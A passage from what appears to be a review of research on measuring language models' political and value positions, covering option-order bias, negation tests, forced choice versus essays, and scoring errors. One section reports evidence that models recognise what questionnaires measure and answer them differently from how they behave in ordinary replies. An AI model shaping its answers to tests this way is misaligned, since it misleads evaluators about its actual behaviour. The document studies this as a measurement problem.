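People who feel sure of their opinion are less affected by such changes. The nine models showed no consistent relation between how concentrated an answer was and how much it changed. In the 7B and 13B base models, more concentrated answers tended to change more when the researchers reversed the options (the correlation between uncertainty and change was −0.50 and −0.66). A preference for a letter would produce this pattern, because the answer would be concentrated on that letter whatever option it labelled. In the 70B chat model,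 the correlation was +0.47, as one would expect from a respondent with opinions. This is only one model, but the result fits the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that tuned models' answers depend more on content.

### When a weaker habit looks like a stronger view

Post-training may therefore weaken order effects, although the studies don't fully agree. The reversal effect shrank in all three Llama 2 pairs, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found about the same A-bias before and after tuning. *RBCorr* (2026), which uses benchmark questions instead of survey questions, reports that tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than their base versions.

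If tuning does weaken the habit, the average over orders can shift even though the model's response to the content hasn't changed. Suppose, for example, that the content of a question makes "support" three times as likely as "oppose", so a model with no order habit would choose it 75% of the time. Suppose also that the base model's habit multiplies the odds of the first option by 50. The odds of "support" are then 150 to 1 when it comes first and 3 to 50 when it comes second. The probabilities are 0.99 and 0.06, which average 0.52. If tuning reduces the factor from 50 to 2, the odds become 6 to 1 and 3 to 2, the probabilities 0.86 and 0.60, and the average 0.73.

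In this example, averaging over both orders would show support rising from 52% to 73%, even though the content favored support by 3 to 1 both before and after tuning. Averaging cancels the direction of an order habit, but a strong habit still moves the average toward 50%, which is another form of attenuation. Multiplying the odds of support in the two orders and taking the square root gives 3 to 1 in both cases. This calculation needs the model's probabilities, and it assumes that the effects of habit and content on the odds multiply. Where only the chosen answers are available, researchers should at least report the order effect next to the average.

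The small base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested had such a strong A-bias that dilution could hide a lean in their answers. Dilution is a less convincing explanation for the larger base models, which had a weaker A-bias but still averaged out to an even split.

The comparison also has a practical weakness, because base models often don't answer in the required format. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, the base version of Llama 2 7B needed an average of 70 batches of 100 samples to produce 50 valid answers, while the 70B chat model needed two. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which reverses the labels of a rating scale but keeps the numbers in place, also found many more invalid answers from base models, including some that listed several options at once. A base model's valid answers may be a small and unusual part of what it writes.

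### Newer models and the last option

Later studies find order effects of a similar size, but often in the opposite direction. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine tuned models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each model answered the original and eleven altered versions of every question, 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

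All nine models favoured the last option. The most extreme was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose an answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. As the researchers describe it, the reversal changes the order of the answer texts but not of the numbers, so "very important" moves from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale. A preference for high numbers would therefore look the same as a preference for the last position.

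Larger models were more stable. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers to more than half of the altered questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so for fewer than 5%. For eight of the nine models, the most disruptive alteration was to paraphrase the question and reverse the options together. A model that gives stable answers under each change separately may therefore not do so under both.

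*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found that a small Phi-3 model was biased towards later options. Reversing the order of the options moved its average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study corrected for this by reversing the options in half of the samples and converting the answers back to the original order.

Studies disagree on whether models favor "A" or the last option. The difference may come from the models, the prompts or the labels, and no study here varies all three together. *GYROval* describes the direction of the bias as disputed and its size as well established. A researcher can't measure the bias in one model and subtract it from another model's answers.

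Such effects matter more when the differences one wants to measure are small. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They varied the direction of the scale and whether the model had to answer with a number or with the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of people in 15 countries differed with a standard deviation of 0.114. The format often had a larger effect than that on the models' answers. A claim that a model's views resemble those of one country more than another could therefore depend on whether 1 or 4 means "very important".

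Neither Rupprecht and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested base models. Their results show that order and format effects remain after post-training, but not whether post-training reduced or increased them.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues also changed which options were available. Mazeika and colleagues had given GPT-4o forced choices, such as saving some number of people in one country or in another, and had reported that it values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time, and every country scored exactly 0.50.

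They conclude that the forced ranking reflects the format more than stable preferences. This is a convincing reason not to claim that GPT-4o openly favours some lives over others. But the ranking isn't a simple order effect, since a habit of picking the first country would have cancelled out over the two orders. Something about the countries affected the forced answers, while the model consistently chose equality when that option was available. Neither scale can show which of these two results predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

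Models can also have a habit of choosing the middle option. When Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option to World Values Survey questions, the larger models' answers moved towards the centre. With eleven options, all the models except the smallest chose the middle one significantly more often than any other. Neither reversing the scale nor reversing the wording can detect this habit.

### Habits that survive reordering

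If a model picks the left-wing side equally often in every order, those answers can't be explained by a preference for a letter or a position. They could still be explained by a preference for a word, because a model that picks "support" for any policy does so in every order.

Word preferences of this kind are still common. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme preferences for either "yes" or "no" in current tuned and reasoning models answering logic questions. Average accuracy did not reveal these preferences, because a model could be almost always right when the correct answer was "yes" and almost always wrong when it was "no". Opinion questions have no correct answers, so finding such a preference there requires reversing the wording.

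## Do the answers survive rewording and negation?

Researchers vary survey questions by paraphrasing a statement, reversing its meaning, or changing only the instruction around it. The expected answer depends on which change they make, as the statement "The government should cap rents" shows.

| Change | Example | A model that favours rent caps | A model that agrees with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
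| Paraphrase | "There should be a legal limit on rents" | Agrees | Agrees |
| Negation | "The government should not cap rents" | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Opposite | "The government should leave rents to the market" | Disagrees | Agrees |
| New instruction | The same statement, but the model must vote "for" or "against" | Votes "for" | May or may not carry the habit over to the new words |

Negating an item separates the two models in the table, because a negation works like a reverse-keyed item. Paraphrases are useful for finding answers that depend on accidents of wording, but they can't separate these two models, because both agree with the paraphrased item. A model that agrees out of habit will keep agreeing however many paraphrases are tried.

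Some of Dong and colleagues' models looked cautious because they preferred to answer "no", and this habit could also look like a moral view. A model with this habit says "no" when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, which seems to put loyalty first, but it would also say "no" if asked whether the nurse should keep quiet. In a set of dilemmas that always ask whether someone should act, the habit would look like a principled preference for doing nothing.

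A model that gives the same answer to a statement and its negation may tend to agree regardless of content, or it may have overlooked the word "not". Counting how often it agrees with both versions and how often it disagrees with both helps to tell these explanations apart. A tendency to agree mostly produces double agreement. A model that overlooks the negation repeats its first answer, so it will also disagree with both versions when it opposes the original statement.

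### Base and tuned models under paraphrase

In an early study, Moore and colleagues directly compared base and tuned models. They had GPT-4 write questions about topics in the US, China, Germany and Japan, then rephrase and translate them, which gave about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. These include controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. The English questions about the US come in five wordings each, and "yes" is intended to mean the same thing in all five. The matched pairs of base and tuned models include Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B.

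The researchers read the probabilities of the option letters, with the options in random order, and converted them into probabilities of supporting or opposing the topic. For $n$ such distributions $P_1, \dots, P_n$, their measure of inconsistency is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(C^*, P_i)$$

where $D$ is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and $C^*$ is the distribution that is closest to all of them on average. The result is 0 if all the distributions are identical. With two options it reaches its maximum, about 0.46, when the model gives "support" all the probability half of the time and "oppose" all of it the other half.

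The distributions can come from paraphrases of one question or from different questions on one topic. These are the scores across different questions, for US topics in English:

| Respondent | Most consistent topic | Average | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| People (84 participants) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

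The tuned model was less consistent on average, but it was also much less uniform. It scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. People were also consistent on women's rights and inconsistent on euthanasia. (The human scores are probably too high, because people could only answer one way or the other, while the models could show a small change as a small shift in probability.)

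The base model's even scores are what one would expect if the topic had little effect on its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar when they averaged over the order of the options. To get usable answers, Moore and colleagues first showed the base models an example question whose answer was "yes", which may also have made the models' answers more alike.

Across paraphrases, the tuned models were again less consistent than their base versions, except possibly Llama 3. The paper's text describes the tuned Llama 3 as about 33% less consistent, but a figure caption lists Llama 3 as the exception to this pattern.

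Comparing answers to different questions on a topic partly tests for yes-saying, because "yes" doesn't always count as support. For example, "yes" to a question about supporting factory farming counts as opposition to animal rights. A model that always answers "yes" therefore looks inconsistent on topics where "yes" means support for some questions and opposition for others, and perfectly consistent on topics where it always means support. "Yes" means support in 65% of the controversial US questions and 94% of the uncontroversial ones. This could explain part of the result that tuned models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, but not all of it, because the models were also more consistent across paraphrases of uncontroversial questions, and a paraphrase doesn't change what "yes" means.

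### Reversing 239 policy statements

*Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) introduced ProbVAA, a dataset of 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven EU countries. These applications are questionnaires that match voters with parties. Each statement comes with paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, replaced the loose paraphrases with four grammatical changes. They turned active sentences into passive ones, moved the emphasis with either "It is … that" or "What … is", and replaced verbs with longer phrases, such as "make a request for" instead of "request". They kept the negated and opposite versions. In one example, organisers of events "should be able to", "should not be able to" or "should be unable to" ask for a vaccination certificate.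 A respondent cannot consistently reject both the original statement and its negated or opposite version, as they could with statements for and against more immigration.

They tested four tuned models, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion. Each model rated its agreement with every version 30 times on a seven-point scale. They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1, and counted a model as taking a side only if the 95% confidence interval of its average rating lay entirely above 0.1 or entirely below −0.1. For the pairs in which a model took a side on both versions, they calculated how often the two answers contradicted each other. A model contradicted itself if it changed sides after a change of grammar, or stayed on the same side of the scale after a reversal.

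| Model | Lowest contradiction rate for any rewrite | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 14.3% |

Negations and opposites caused the most contradictions, and paraphrases with longer verb phrases caused the fewest. A study limited to paraphrases would therefore have made these models look more reliable than they are. The contradiction rates don't show whether the models tended to agree or disagree regardless of content, because agreeing with both a statement and its negation counts the same as disagreeing with both. Reporting the two separately would help, as would averaging the raw ratings of each statement and its negation to estimate the direction and size of any such bias.

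Larger models contradicted themselves less often, but they also took a side less often. Gemma 3 4B took a side on nearly all statements and Gemma 3 12B on slightly more than half. The contradiction rate excludes pairs without two clear answers, so a model can lower its rate by staying near the middle of the scale.

Changing the grammar also shifted answers that stayed on the same side. For Gemma 3 4B, answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the seven-point scale between two versions with the same meaning, and by 2.1 to 2.3 points between different policies. Repeating an identical prompt typically changed the answer by no more than about 0.4 points. The content of the statement therefore had the largest effect, but grammar mattered more than random variation.

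Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to find where in the models these changes arise. They saved a model's activations while it processed the original statement, inserted them one component at a time while it processed the rewritten one, and measured how much of the original answer came back. Patching restored the most when applied to the output of the middle and late layers, at the last position before the answer. The pattern was similar whether the rewrite kept the meaning or reversed it. This result can't be used to tell whether a value or a habit produced the answer, because the output of a late layer already combines most of what the model has computed, so replacing it would restore the original answer in either case.

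### Changing the instruction

Other studies keep the political content the same and change the instruction. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had language models vote on real motions: 2,701 from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They found that the models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties.

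Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the Dutch and Norwegian motions with different instructions. They added detail, reversed the order of the two answers, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". Models with about 7 billion parameters changed some of their votes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the two they class as large, rarely did. The positions of all the models relative to the parties stayed nearly the same.

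Changing the answer words helps check whether a model prefers a particular word. But the motions were never reversed, so a general habit of approving proposals could persist across every version of the instruction. A model that approved everything would agree most with the parties that had supported the most motions. Chen and colleagues also report that models which strongly favoured one of the two votes changed that vote less often. Either a habit or firm opinions on most motions would produce this pattern.

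In another part of their study, they attributed motions to particular parties without changing the text. Most models became less willing to support a motion when the party was right-wing, and GPT-4o-mini did so strongly in all three countries. This is harder to explain as a habit, because a fixed tendency to vote "for" or "against" wouldn't depend on the party's name. The models may be responding to the party's reputation rather than the policy, so the result is better evidence of a political lean than of a view on any one issue.

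### How to read "118 of 216"

Some headline figures combine rewording with attempts at persuasion. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine tuned models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes. Another model classified the stance of each written answer, and the researchers took the majority stance across three paraphrases as the tested model's position. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%), this position stayed the same under every further change they tried.

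These changes test different things:

| Change | Combinations in which the position changed |
|---|---|
| Add an argument for the other side | 45 of 216 |
| Add a short argument for each side | 37 of 216 |
| Reverse or reframe the question | 27 of 216 |
| Ask in a local language | 30 (fewer models and issues) |

Only the reversed questions test for a habit of picking "yes", and they changed the position in 12.5% of cases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek never changed position, GPT-5 changed twice, and the small Mistral 7B changed eight times. A model that changes its position after reading a counter-argument may be too easy to persuade, but that is different from a habit of picking "yes", and people with values also respond to arguments.

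Even some of the 27 changed answers may reflect consistent positions, because not all of the reversed questions are true opposites. Changing "justified" to "unjustified" in a question about Russia starting the war reverses its meaning, but changing "Palestinians" to "Israelis" in a question about whether they are entitled to their land does not, since a respondent can say "yes" to both versions.

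Every model also changed its answer on at least one issue when Alali and colleagues paraphrased the direct question. Mistral 7B did so on 11 of the 24 issues. Taking the majority of three paraphrases hides these changes, so a position that counts as stable may have appeared in only two of the three answers.

### Stable totals and unstable answers

A model's overall score can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. Suppose a model would take the left-wing side on 80 of 100 statements if it responded only to their content, but incidental wording has a 20% chance of flipping each answer. On average, it takes the left-wing side on 64 of those 80 and on 4 of the other 20, or 68 in total. A second set of paraphrases would also give about 68, but around 32 of the 100 answers would differ between the two sets. The total is stable because changes in one direction offset those in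 the other. At 68 rather than 80, it also understates the model's lean, which is another case of attenuation.

Answers can also survive paraphrasing but not negation. Suppose a model agrees with every statement, and agreement is the left-wing answer to 60 of the 100. Its score is 60 with every set of paraphrases, and no individual answer changes. But if the researchers reverse all the statements, the score drops to 40.

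Small differences between totals can also depend on the wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five tuned models on the Political Compass, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. The models answered the official English, Spanish and French versions, new machine translations from the English, and paraphrases made by translating each version into German and back. The table shows how much further right each model's economic score was in Spanish than in English. A negative figure means the Spanish score was further left.

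| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Paraphrases in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

GPT-3.5 seems more right-wing in Spanish than in English with both the official versions and the new translation, but the paraphrases remove the difference. They also create a leftward shift in three models that had almost none before. Much of this probably comes from changes in the English scores, because paraphrasing moved the English economic scores of four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and the French-English gap changed in the same direction as the Spanish-English gap.

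Some differences between languages remained after paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 was still 2.6 points further right in French than in English, down from 4.8. The overall leftward lean was more consistent, with all five models left of centre on the economic axis in all three languages of the official test. But four or five of the ten pairwise comparisons between models reversed in Spanish or French, though Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that some of these models had almost the same score to begin with.

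The kind of stability that matters depends on the claim. To show that a model leans left overall, researchers need a total score that stays left of centre when they reword and reverse the statements. This can hold even if many single answers are unreliable. The total isn't enough to show that the model favours higher immigration, because answers on other topics can produce the same score. For that claim, the model must consistently favour higher immigration across several statements on the topic, including statements that oppose it. One inconsistent answer doesn't refute the claim, but an even split between support and opposition does. Claims about values usually require this consistency on a specific topic.

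*Beyond prompt brittleness* first checks which ProbVAA answers stay reliable across versions of the statements and prompts, then looks at the positions those answers express. Overall, the models agreed more with left-wing parties. By policy area, they tended to support environmental protection, but also law and order, which is not a typical left-wing cause. They tended to show no preference on migration and foreign policy. Someone who saw only the overall result would expect a left-wing position on immigration, which the reliable answers didn't support.

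## Do forced choices agree with what models write freely?

Even when the options are reordered or a statement is reworded, the model is still answering a questionnaire. People rarely use chatbots that way. They ask for advice, an explanation or a draft, and any value the model holds should affect those answers too.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of the two formats in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. The test offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option.

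### The Political Compass Test without forcing

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten tuned models the list of options without requiring them to choose one. The two versions of GPT-4 never chose an option, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 did so once between them. The Llama 2 models chose one for 6.5 to 45.2% of the statements, and the two Mistral 7B models for 71.0 and 75.8%.

The researchers then read 100 of the answers that contained no valid choice. The model wrote that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them, but only six were outright refusals. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 and argued for one side in 22.

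Next they tested four versions of a demand to choose. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers under any version, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, and the older Mistral model always complied. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. This experiment counted valid answers regardless of which side they took, so it mainly shows that the wording of the demand affects which models a study can score.

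The researchers varied the opening question in ten ways for the two most compliant models, the older Mistral and a version of GPT-3.5. Mistral's economic score was −3.6 when they asked for its "perspective" on the statements and −6.0 when they asked how it "perceives" them, where negative means left. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

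### The same statements as essays

In the last experiment, the models wrote free text about the statement, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. The prompts still told them to take a clear stance rather than stay neutral. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels in 99 to 100% of a sample of 200.

GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its essays, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the opposite direction for either model. Either a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements or a habit of disagreeing in essays would produce this pattern. Röttger and colleagues mention a general tendency to disagree in the open format, and 79% of the essays in the hand-labelled sample expressed disagreement.

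They also report that the essays were more right-wing on economic questions and more libertarian on social ones. About two thirds of the changes on the economic scale went from left to right. But if every change is from "agree" to "disagree", its political direction depends only on the statement's wording. The essays may therefore show a different political position or just more disagreement, and only essays on reversed statements could separate the two.

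Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier study that negated the test's statements, though only in multiple-choice form. GPT-3.5 still came out left-libertarian, but much closer to the centre. This is consistent with GPT-3.5 having a real left-libertarian lean that its tendency to agree with statements had exaggerated.

### When the first token and the text disagree

Multiple-choice answers can also be wrong when researchers look only at the probabilities of the answer letters. If the model would have begun with "Sure" or "I'm sorry", the letters share the little probability that remains, but researchers still count the most probable letter as the model's answer.

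In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the answer letter a model gives the highest probability differs from the option it chooses in its written answer. They gave six tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each in ten different option orders. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers, and it identified the option chosen in each text with 99% accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, the letter and the text differed in up to 66.2% of cases. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% in the 70B version.

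Refusals account for much of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B declined to answer up to 51.4% of the questions, yet one of the answer letters always has the highest probability, and that letter usually stands for an opinion. A researcher who reads only the letters therefore records a view that the model would not have written. Some of the low refusal rates in OpinionQA could have the same cause, though Santurkar and colleagues tested other models. Still, a considerable share of the mismatches came from texts that did choose an option.

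Showing Llama 2 70B an example of the answer format made its most probable letter agree less often with the answer it wrote. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction without an example. The written answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

Text answers were also less sensitive to option order in five of the six models. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested this on general knowledge questions with four options. The last two columns give the entropy of the answers when the option order changes. Lower entropy means more consistent answers.

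| Model | Letter and text differ | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, text | Entropy, letter | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The advantage of text grows with the mismatch and disappears in Mistral, which usually starts its answer with the letter. When a model starts with something else, the letter probabilities carry little information about its choice, and a preference for "A" can easily decide which letter is most probable. For the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the text was less biased than the letter probabilities even after the researchers corrected those probabilities for such preferences.

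Knowledge questions have right answers, so consistent answers can also be checked for accuracy. Here the text answers were both more consistent and more often correct. Opinion questions allow no such check, and consistency can mislead. Llama 2 7B's text answers showed no order bias in one section on moral scenarios because it refused all 895 questions.

### Text is not always the steadier measure

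On value questions, the advantage of text is less clear. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared letter probabilities, ten sampled text answers, and scores for the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". They also varied the prompt style and the order and labels of the options.

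In the Llama and Qwen families, text was less sensitive than letters to the order and labels of the options. Across prompt styles, neither method was consistently better. Both became more stable in larger models. (Shen and colleagues counted a text without a valid option as an even split over all options, a choice that affects any model that often refuses.)

Scoring the whole answer was the most stable method overall. Part of this stability may come from its formula, which uses the inverse of perplexity. For an answer of $n$ tokens this is

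$$\frac{1}{\text{perplexity}} = P(\text{answer})^{1/n}$$

The root makes the options' probabilities more equal. If one four-token answer is 16 times as probable as another, the formula makes it only twice as probable, so the split becomes 67 to 33 instead of 94 to 6. A flatter distribution can shift less when the prompt changes.

### The same situations as ratings, choices and free answers

If two formats use different questions, their results may disagree because the questions differ. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same 5,144 situations in each format. These are everyday, social and moral dilemmas, and conflicts about the use of AI. The study tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 tuned and 15 base. Each model rated the possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own short answer.

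In one situation, GLM-4.7's ratings, pairwise choices and freely written answer all differed. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight pairwise comparisons. Its own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Across models, ratings and choices agreed fairly well. All 17 configurations that gave enough usable answers to calculate an effect tended to choose the response they had rated higher, in each of the four collections of situations. The median model did so about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ten configurations, all tuned, also passed every coverage and consistency check the researchers had set in advance.

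To include the free answers in the comparison, the researchers used each format's answers to rank ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and power. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The two correlations involving free answers are tentative because the main scoring method found a value in only 53.1% of the texts, and no configuration met the researchers' coverage requirement in all four collections.

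In a further test, the model had to choose between its own earlier answer and each of the prepared responses. Scores ranged from −1 (always the prepared response) to +1 (always its own), and pairs where the choice changed with the order counted as 0. The median was +0.79, and all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own answers. This is the closest agreement between free text and forced choice in the study, but it may not come from shared values, because a model could also prefer its own answer for its wording and style.

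*STONIC* provides little evidence about the effect of post-training. It includes 13 matched families of base and tuned models, but no difference between base and tuned models remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Base models often failed to answer in the required format, so many of their results are missing.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

The best evidence on matched pairs comes from Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave eight open-weight tuned models two questionnaires on Schwartz's values and two on personality. They then measured the probability each model assigned to five prepared replies to each of 104 real requests for advice or conversation. Ratings from 681 people had shown which values and traits each reply expresses. To score a model on a value, they averaged the log probabilities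 of the replies that express it within each request, then averaged the results over all requests with at least one such reply. This method falls between a questionnaire and free text, because the model neither has to pick an option nor writes the replies.

The two values questionnaires ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the reply probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. For personality, the correlation was 0.77 between the questionnaires, but only 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two kinds of item are not unrelated.

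Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire is measuring. When asked whether an item measured a given value or trait, the models did well on questionnaire items (an average F1 score of 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) and very poorly on the everyday requests (0.09). The researchers then rewrote the questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the intended trait explained 24% of the variation in the personality answers, down from 49%. The drop on the values questionnaire, from 53% to 43%, was smaller and is weaker evidence.

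They repeated this with four pairs of base and tuned models. On the original values questionnaire, tuning raised the share explained by the intended value from 42% to 61% on average. On the rewritten items, the share was 45% both before and after tuning. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs, although four pairs are too few for a significant result (p = 0.06). Post-training seems to have made the answers more orderly mainly where the item's purpose was easy to recognise.

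Tuning also changed the replies, but not in the same way as it changed the questionnaire answers. Scores for prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaire, but in the replies they rose in seven and fell in five. The changes in the replies were similar across model pairs (an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same direction) but almost unrelated to the changes on the questionnaire (−0.10). A study that used only the questionnaire would have reported that tuning made models more prosocial.

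The low correlations may also arise because the probability of a prepared reply depends on its length and wording as well as on the value it expresses. Song and colleagues adjusted for length and the gap between the methods remained, but differences in wording are harder to remove. Scores for replies that expressed the same value also varied about as much as scores for a random group of replies. If most of that variation is noise, it would keep the correlation with any questionnaire low. The scores changed in similar ways across model pairs, so they aren't pure noise, though those changes could partly reflect a shared change in style.

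### Stated values and choices between actions

Another way to check a questionnaire is to ask what someone should do in a concrete situation. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions, each based on one of Schwartz's ten values. This produced 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models from American and Chinese developers answered questions from this set and a standard values questionnaire, as did 47 people.

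The average correlation between a respondent's stated values and the values behind their choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Since the link is weak in people too, it can't show by itself that the models' questionnaire answers are mere habit. Rewording the prompt changed the choices less than the questionnaire answers. The coefficient of variation, which measures relative spread, was 2.5% for the choices and 9.3% for the questionnaire.

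All ten models chose almost the same mix of values, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between any two of them. The human average also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, although individual people differed widely. This agreement could mean that training gives all models the same values, or that some of the actions were better advice. If helping a relative is usually the most sensible reply to a post, most respondents will choose it whatever else they value.

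Shen and colleagues found a similarly weak link using a different design. For each survey question, GPT-4-turbo wrote scenarios with two actions based on opposite values. For a question about the importance of family, one scenario has a spouse suggest that elderly parents move in, and the main character either agrees or proposes a nearby care home. The models rated each action separately. The correlation between these ratings and the models' survey answers was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Text answers predicted the ratings better in two Qwen models, with correlations of around 0.4, but not in general.

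### How errors in reading the text distort a comparison

Free text needs a person or a model to decide what it expresses, and this adds errors that multiple-choice answers don't have. Suppose a share $s$ of a model's texts supports a policy and the rest oppose it, and the judge classifies a share $a$ of each kind correctly. Then

$$\text{measured support} = as + (1-a)(1-s)$$

Such errors move the measured share towards 50%. If 80% of the texts support the policy, a judge with 95% accuracy labels 77% of them as supportive, and one with 75% accuracy labels 65%. This matters when comparing base and tuned models, because base models often produce rambling text. If a judge were 75% accurate on the base models' texts and 95% accurate on the tuned models' texts, measured support would rise by 12 points even if the true share stayed at 80%. Errors that favour one side would be worse, since they could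 make evenly split texts appear to lean that way.

The problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. The judge in Röttger and colleagues' study was almost always right about whether an essay agreed with a statement, so its errors can't explain 19 and 23 reversals. Simpler tools can fail badly even on such questions. In *My Answer is C*, searching the answer for the option's text identified the choice only 55% of the time.

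Finding values in a text is much harder than finding its stance. *STONIC* applied five scoring methods to the same free answers. Four of them gave the same leading value as the fifth, used as a reference, in 31 to 82% of cases. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on 200 of the texts (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Some of the gap between free answers and the other formats in that study may therefore come from the scoring.

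### Does forcing reveal a preference or create one?

Some researchers think forced choice gets past a model's trained politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues, whom Röttger and colleagues quote, wrote that forced-choice prompts leave the model free to show its inherent biases. Röttger and colleagues object that a side taken only under pressure is poor evidence about the model. Khan and colleagues made a similar argument about GPT-4o, which ranked lives by country when it had to choose but otherwise rated them all equally.

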